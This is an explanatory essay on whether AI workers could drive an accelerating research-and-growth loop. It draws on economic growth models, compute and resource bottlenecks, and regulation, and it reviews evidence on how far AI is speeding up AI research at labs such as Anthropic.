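Extra AI sessions added much less variety than extra people did, until the researchers gave each session a different identity, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Their explanation is that each person knows only a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, and so starts from a different place, while a model averages over everyone's knowledge and starts from nearly the same place every time.

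When the sessions with different identities also listed short ideas first and then revised them to be less alike, they produced 240 combinations, compared with 196 from the same number of people. Revising ideas this way did not help people. But the study measured variety, and varied product ideas can still be bad.

Other remedies helped less. Using ten different models instead of asking one model ten times raised the effective number of distinct hypotheses in materials science only from 2.9 to 3.6, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request made answers look more varied, but they could not show that it increased the number of ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that better prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models still proposed similar ones. This is probably because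 companies train their models on much the same text. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) therefore recommends deliberately giving AI systems different data and search methods.

It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering explore a wider range of hypotheses than others, although none suggested without prompting that an effect might not exist. But Deng and colleagues found that the first ideas from GPT-5.6, a newer reasoning model, were even more alike than those from GPT-4o.

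Overlapping ideas lower λ in the research equation. The published estimates of returns to software research come from human teams. If the true returns were 1.2 for people and AI workers had half the λ of people, returns would fall to 0.6, well below the threshold of 1 for the software loop.

### Workers without a childhood

AI workers also have advantages over people. Jones objected to relying on better education because every generation has to start learning from zero. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Unlike a person's skills, a trained model's skills are non-rival, like a spreadsheet program. Training the next model still takes time, but a new copy doesn't need the 20 years or more that a newborn needs to become a researcher.

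Copies of an AI worker can also share what they learn. Kremer's model assumes that ideas eventually spread around the world, which once took centuries, but a company can give a new method to all its AI workers in one update. Their knowledge doesn't disappear when one of them stops running, whereas Bernstein and colleagues found that human inventors produced less after a co-author died.

Exact copying has a drawback, though. In Henrich's formula for skills, progress depends on how much skill is lost in copying and how much learners' results vary. Perfect copying eliminates the losses but also reduces the variation, and a large population helps only because someone in it might outdo the expert. Ignoring copying losses, if AI workers varied half as much as people, it would take about 1.8 million of them to match the progress of 1,000 people. Henrich was describing crafts, so the numbers are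 only an illustration, but they show why a company might want its AI workers to differ from one another.

### Who buys the inventions?

In the market-size studies, more customers led companies to invent more. AI workers do not buy medicines or clothes, so if they replaced population growth as a source of ideas, they would not add customers as people do.

Higher incomes can make up for some of this. The $1 billion drug in the earlier example lost money with 10 million patients paying $50 each, but it would make a profit of $500 million if each could pay $150. This doesn't work for everything, since someone with three times the income doesn't buy three times as much salt. Companies would have more reason to invent things people want more of as they get richer, such as better health care.

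Who receives the income also matters. In Hanson's model, human wages may fall while people who own machines become richer. The market for cheap everyday goods could then shrink, while companies that run AI workers would spend heavily on chips, electricity and robots. Inventors of better chips would have plenty of customers, but new ideas might mostly serve the growth of the AI industry.

Cheap AI research would also reduce the number of customers an invention needs. If AI cut the cost of developing the drug to $300 million, 10 million patients paying $50 each would make it profitable. The October mathematics results are an extreme case. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that the computing for each one cost $100 to $1,000. That figure leaves out the far larger cost of building the model, which OpenAI can recover only if people or companies pay for something the model does.

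## What could keep an AI-driven loop from speeding up growth?

Even if AI workers are as inventive as people, growth could fail to speed up. Energy and land may run short, some work may still need people, each round of the feedback loop takes time, and governments or customers may limit the use of AI. Critics also object that no economy has ever grown by 30 percent a year.

### Tasks that only people can do

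Cheap and abundant machines do not make people proportionally richer. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. The computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such remaining steps weak links.

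Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this idea into a growth model. Production consists of many tasks, all of them essential. Either a person or a machine can do a task, and companies choose whichever is cheaper. As in Tadepalli's model, σ measures how well one task can make up for another, and they set it at 0.3. Suppose that some tasks now account for a share v of output, and that machines begin to do an unlimited amount of them. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

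(1 / (1 − v))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the increase in output for software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, and for all work that people could do remotely on a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third.

| Unlimited supply of | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All computer-based work | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Unlimited software adds little because the economy also needs food, buildings and nursing, which software does not produce. The income share of computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent even though computing power grew enormously, which supports a low elasticity of substitution (σ).

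The formula behind the 19 percent figure holds all other work fixed, so it treats people who lose computer-based jobs as producing nothing. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and did them equally well, output would rise by 48 percent instead.

To simulate how automation might spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which of a long list of tasks machines were doing in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. They estimate that the productivity of machines rose at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kinds of work. This estimate is fragile, since the minimum gap drops to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply.

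The simulation has two main versions, which differ in how fast machines improve.

| | Machines improve as they have across the economy | Machines improve everywhere as fast as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

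These figures come from a preliminary March 2026 draft, and Jones revised some of them upward in slides two months later. Growth in the faster version now reaches 13 percent by 2040. That version starts at twice the actual growth rate, so it shows what much faster automation would do but does not describe the present economy.

The slower version still allows fast growth in the long run. In its baseline case, a 1 percent rise in research spending eventually raises income per person by about 0.95 percent. If that figure were above 1, growth would explode. At 0.95, with the population growing by 1 percent a year, income growth very slowly approaches 19 percent a year. At 0.9 it would approach 9 percent. Because such a small difference changes the long-run rate so much, nobody can predict that rate from such data.

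If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a high cost of automation is enough for people to keep such work for good if computing power is limited. If computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any cost.

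### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

Jones and Tonetti's equations show why fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks in the model by Davidson and colleagues. When machines take over a task, the workers who did it can move to the remaining tasks, which removes part of the bottleneck. If machines' share of income stays the same, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year raises income per person by about 2.5 percent a year. Automating 4 percent raises it by 6 percent, and automating 17 percent by 30 percent. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year would therefore require automation at about ten times its historical pace.

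Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that AI is likely to speed up growth. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia through the night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. This forecast depends on robots improving very quickly. Jones points out that self-driving cars have taken more than 20 years to develop since they first completed a desert race in 2005.

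Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticizes the structure of the model. The model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and it keeps λ and φ constant even though AI might help researchers find and combine earlier results. Changing each of these assumptions would probably speed up growth in the simulation, but Coey has not modeled these changes. Companies have also always had good reason to automate expensive human work, and the historical pace already reflects this, which weakens the point about bottlenecks.

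*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as they collect data. In the model, automation spreads fast enough to outweigh the growing cost of the remaining human tasks. Such models show that weak links need not stop growth from speeding up, but how long they delay it depends on how soon machines can do the hardest tasks. Economic data from before 2023 provide little evidence about that timing.

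### How long one round of the loop takes

In the models so far, output affects research continuously. In reality, the feedback comes in steps, because someone has to train an AI model or build a factory before it can help produce the next one. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time and proves that growth can become infinite at a finite date only if the generation time shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

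If each round of the loop takes at least a month, at most 120 rounds can happen in ten years. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total after ten years is finite, even if each round multiplies AI capability by a larger number than the last. To reach infinity by some date, the loop must complete infinitely many rounds before then, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount.

If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If rounds instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length has no limit, so infinitely many rounds can't fit into any finite period. But more than 12,000 rounds would still fit into the first ten years, so growth could be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite.

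The generation time matters more for ordinary growth rates. The table uses rough times and supposes that every round doubles the number of workers.

| Loop | Time for one round | Growth in workers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Children grow up and have children | 30 years | 2.3% |
| AI workers pay for a chip factory, which makes chips for more AI workers | 3 years | 26% |
| AI workers train a more efficient model, so the same chips run more of them | 6 months | 300% |

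The human figure is close to the fastest growth world population has ever reached. A loop that has to wait for chip factories to be built would grow slightly slower than 30 percent, unless each round more than doubled the workforce. Ord estimates that an even slower step, designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips, could take decades. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but these improvements soon run out if the underlying model stays the same.

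Companies may find ways to shorten the slow steps. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that training a model from scratch takes months, but find possible workarounds that could still allow a runaway loop. Ord expects each round of the loop to take some minimum time. Growth would then speed up while the rounds got shorter, settle at a high constant rate, and finally slow down as AI approached the limits of its hardware or training data.

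The simulated singularity within six years therefore suggests that growth could become very fast around then, not that output would actually become infinite.

### Energy, land and experiments

The farming economy had a fixed supply of land, and an economy of AI workers would have to share land, minerals and perhaps energy. If the world economy kept growing by 3.5 percent a year for a century, it would become about 30 times as large. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites the historian Ian Morris, who argues that there are not enough of the resources we now use for an economy that large. At 30 percent a year, the economy would reach the same size in 13 years.

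Under the acceleration condition, growth stops speeding up once γ, here the share of output due to natural resources, exceeds the returns to research. How soon that happens depends on how fast γ rises as AI workers and machines multiply but natural resources don't.

The table assumes that λ is 1 and 1 − φ is 3.1, which gives returns of 0.32. It also assumes that γ starts at 5 percent and that σ, which here measures how well other inputs can replace resources, is 0.5.

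| Fixed-input share γ | AI workers and machines per unit of resources, compared with the start | Length of the next doubling of the workforce, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 0.77 |
| 32% | 8.9 times | 0.99 |
| 50% | 19 times | 1.5 |

At first, each doubling takes a little over half as long as the one before. Doublings have stopped getting shorter by the time AI workers and machines have grown about ninefold, and then they get longer. The result depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.8, the number of AI workers and machines per unit of resources could grow more than 6,000-fold before γ reached 0.32. If σ were 0.3, growth would stop speeding up after only a 2.6-fold increase.

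Erdil and Besiroglu object that critics who say resources will stop explosive growth rarely estimate when. The objection is fair, because a limit that takes effect after a thousandfold increase in output would hardly matter for the next few decades. Unlike the supply of land, the supply of energy can also grow, because the sun supplies the earth with several thousand times as much energy as people use and an economy can build more solar panels to capture it. Building them takes time, which would slow the loop without necessarily ending it. Bayesian Investor expects energy, rather than human labor, to be the main constraint after 2030.

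A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold back research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes a dispute over whether AI researchers could make up for it. If thinking and experiments contribute equally to research, and the number of experiments stays constant, doubling the number of AI researchers has only half the effect that λ would suggest. Returns to software research of 1.2 would then fall to 0.6, too low for growth to speed up on a fixed number of chips. Economy-wide returns would fall from 0.32 to 0.16, still above a γ of 0.1.

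The economy can also make more and better chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about an 80 percent chance that improvements in chip production alone would sustain an acceleration.

Even with plenty of computing power, researchers can't divide a problem into ever more pieces. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that λ should not stay constant as the number of researchers becomes huge, because at some point additional researchers have nothing useful to do in parallel. The essay still concludes that automated research would probably cause a technological explosion. But the standard estimates of λ are a poor guide to when it would happen, because they come from much smaller groups of researchers.

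### Decisions to slow down

Governments could prevent an acceleration that economics would otherwise allow, but the effect would depend heavily on the measure. Jones suggests taxing AI chips and spending the money on safety. In the model of full automation, this tax would delay the acceleration but not prevent it, because whether growth accelerates does not depend on the cost of an AI worker.

A law that permanently reserved some essential tasks for people would eventually end the acceleration. If people kept 5 percent of all tasks and σ were 0.3, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for partial automation implies that output could rise about 70-fold before the human tasks stopped its growth. Restrictions on AI research could also keep growth from speeding up. Ord lists limits on how much AI capability may increase per month, pauses when AI reaches certain levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement.

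Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last, because countries would have to agree to them and keep enforcing them as AI became cheaper to train. Suppose one country allowed everything and grew by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent. If it began with a tenth of the others' combined output, it would catch up within ten years. This would put great pressure on the others to relax their rules. But enforcement is easier where one company controls an essential step. Jones's example of a weak link is the chip-printing machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

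Pressure to regulate may also grow before the economic gains arrive. Jones expects weak links to delay the benefits of AI but bring its dangers closer, since an attacker needs to damage only one link, such as the financial system. A disaster before growth had sped up would make strict rules much more likely.

Customers might insist that people do some kinds of work. FAI observes that machines can already pour coffee, but people in Washington still pay baristas several times what baristas earn in India. In Hanson's model, growth stays explosive if human services remain 5 percent of output. But if people spent a growing share of their income on human services as machine-made goods became cheaper, those services would limit growth.

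### Growth that nobody has seen

According to FAI's essay, 30 percent growth is hard to imagine for any sustained period, because even countries that copied existing technology from richer ones never grew that fast. Rapid growth in one industry also doesn't show that the whole economy can speed up. Productivity in the American computer industry rose by almost 13 percent a year between 1987 and 2017, but the economy as a whole did not grow faster.

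Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth has never been faster partly because human populations cannot grow faster. In the semi-endogenous models that economists use to explain modern growth, the highest lasting growth rate should roughly match the fastest population growth, and it has. Past growth rates would then be weak evidence of how fast an economy that could manufacture workers would grow. But this reply works only if the models are right about why growth was slow.

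World economic growth has risen tenfold before, as it would in the proposed increase from 3 to 30 percent. World output grew by about a quarter of a percent a year in the sixteenth century and by 2.6 percent a year between 1900 and 1950. Someone living in 1600 could have correctly objected that 2.6 percent growth was unprecedented. Because that increase took about four centuries, it is a precedent for the size of the proposed change but not for its speed.

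Four centuries is about 13 human generations. If an AI-driven acceleration also took 13 rounds of its feedback loop, it would last about 40 years if each round required building a chip factory, and between six and seven years if each round only required training a model. Nobody knows whether the number of rounds would be similar, but because each round could be much shorter than a human generation, the absence of a fast acceleration among people is weak evidence about AI workers.

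## How much of the new loop can be measured so far?

An AI-driven loop has to run from output to AI workers to research and back to output. By late 2026, researchers could estimate the supply of chips fairly well. Their estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research were rough and partly contradictory, and AI's measured effect on national output was still small.

### From output to AI workers

Nobody counts AI workers directly, so the nearest measure is the hardware that could run them. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect only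 a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The capacity to run AI workers has grown faster than computing power, because AI workers also need memory and fast connections between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that includes these, and finds that the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) rose 4.6-fold while computing power rose 2.6-fold. The human population has never grown by much more than 2 percent a year.

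*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many working hours AI agents could supply. Li and Bye projected shipments through 2027 of the specialized memory that limits chip production, calculated how many chips it would allow, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. Working day and night on the most capable models, these agents would supply as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper model, the figure is 8 billion. The estimate depends heavily on which model one accepts as a worker, and it compares only hours, not the quality of the work.

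Chip figures are also imperfect. Nvidia doesn't consistently report its sales by type of chip, so Epoch AI has to infer them from the company's revenue.

A more serious problem is funding. In the loop, the output of AI workers buys more AI workers, but outside investors still provide most of the money AI companies spend, even though the companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The largest builders of data centers are also stretching their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

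Li and Bye calculate that the planned chips would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year even if only a fifth of them earned money at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing at its recent pace, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Chip sales therefore measure how much investors expect AI workers to earn, and are much weaker evidence that this revenue can already pay for the workers' successors.

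### From AI workers to research

Only some of these chips do research. Much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading AI companies, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That could be a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, and Cunningham and colleagues found no published figures that show which.

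AI systems have become better at the tasks that make up AI research. In 2023 they could complete only tasks that take a person seconds, while the best can now complete tasks that take experts hours to days (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks to METR's measure of task length in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). AI systems are still improving exponentially on tasks with checkable answers, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

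AI models do much worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Choosing a research direction requires the same kind of judgment.

Companies also report how much of their work AI does. Chan and colleagues cite figures for Anthropic showing that AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

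The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Suppose that writing code takes up a third of a research team's time and AI takes over 80 percent of it without using any of the team's time. The same project then needs 27 percent less time, so the team works about 36 percent faster. If the team also has to wait for experiments, it gains less.

Chan and colleagues note Google's report that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, technical design or thinking of research ideas. This doesn't show how much faster their research has become.

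Estimates of the gain for individual workers vary widely. In 2025, a study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI made engineers less productive. A year later, technical workers in a METR survey said that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of such self-reported gains hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

METR also assessed the speed of research itself at Anthropic, where it had access to internal evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the speedup.

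Outsiders can't check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even a well-measured speedup can have other causes. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, began to rise faster in late 2024, when companies started training models to reason before answering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above even this faster trend, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that this is one data point.

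### Can the speedup sustain itself?

AI companies are also adding staff and chips very quickly, so faster progress doesn't show that the loop could keep accelerating without those additions. To work out what that would take, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software, which halves the computation needed to train a model to a given level, raises the Epoch index by about 4.5 points. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they put the returns to software research at 1. This means that each doubling of efficiency requires twice the research effort.

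The loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points make AI useful enough to double research effort. That is about 15 percent more effort for each point.

Anthropic's best widely available model gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026. One estimate is that each point raised engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. This assumes that AI made no difference to their productivity at the start and had quadrupled it by the end, as Anthropic's engineers estimated. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. If AI only doubled productivity, each point added about 4 percent.

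But the gain per point may have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 17 percent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the returns to research. The table shows the threshold for other published estimates of those returns, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

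| Basis for the estimate | Returns to software research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as in small training runs | 0.37 | 42% |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the largest training runs | 0.83 | 18% |
| Efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume | 1 | 15% |
| Range that Chan and colleagues cite from three fields of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | 13% to 8% |
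| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting all stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 would put the threshold near 14 percent. At the lower end of the table, a gain of 9 percent would be enough. Chan and colleagues judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

The loop could also stop if many new methods work only in training runs that use more chips. Better software would then eventually stop helping a company whose supply of chips is fixed.

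In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A twofold speedup rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large gain, but such a shortage could still appear later.

### From research to output

Scientists outside AI companies are using AI too. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as much as specialized AI tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists use language models for tasks such as reviewing literature, writing and coding.

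Scientists' use of AI is a poor measure of how much they discover, and ideas raise output only after someone has tested them. Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far better than people might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialized materials all take time.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

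The effect on the whole economy also looks small. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence of how much national output rises when AI improves, and AI's measured contribution to GDP is still small compared with its measured abilities.

The loop could be strong inside AI companies even if its effects on output are small. In Jones and Tonetti's model, even an unlimited supply of software would raise output by only about 0.9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve AI, from broad abilities, which raise output elsewhere. Narrow abilities could accelerate while the rest of the economy grew as usual. The loop behind explosive growth needs both kinds of ability, because only higher output can pay for ever more AI workers.

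### Signs that the loop is closing

In an ordinary investment boom, investors build ahead of demand. Construction raises GDP while it lasts, whether or not what gets built is later put to good use. Many of the most quoted AI statistics would look the same in such a boom.

| Measure | If the loop is closing | In an ordinary investment boom |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and capacity to run AI workers | Rise | Rise |
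| GDP growth | Rises | Rises during construction, then falls back |
| Price of AI work | Falls | Falls, especially if there are too many chips |
| AI's share of code | Rises | Can rise just as fast |
| Money for new chips | Comes mainly from what AI workers earn | Comes mainly from investors, loans and other businesses |
| Speed of AI research with the same staff and chips | Keeps rising | Levels off |
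| Extra research effort per point of AI capability | Above the threshold, perhaps 15 percent | Below the threshold |
| Growth of output per hour outside the AI industry | Rises year after year | Stays near its usual rate |

No single sign is enough to show that the loop is operating. AI workers could pay for themselves, as a tractor does, without producing any new ideas. A single wave of automation could also raise productivity growth from 2 to 3 percent. Under the loop, the growth rate should keep rising as AI workers multiply, so it would take several years of productivity figures to distinguish the loop from a single wave of automation.

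Evidence about research could come sooner if companies published it. Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the growth of software efficiency since 2024, the share of research spending that goes to staff, experiments and AI workers, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The best test would be to give randomly chosen teams extra AI labor or computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

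Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardized reports of such figures. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate much of AI research before outsiders saw any sign of it.
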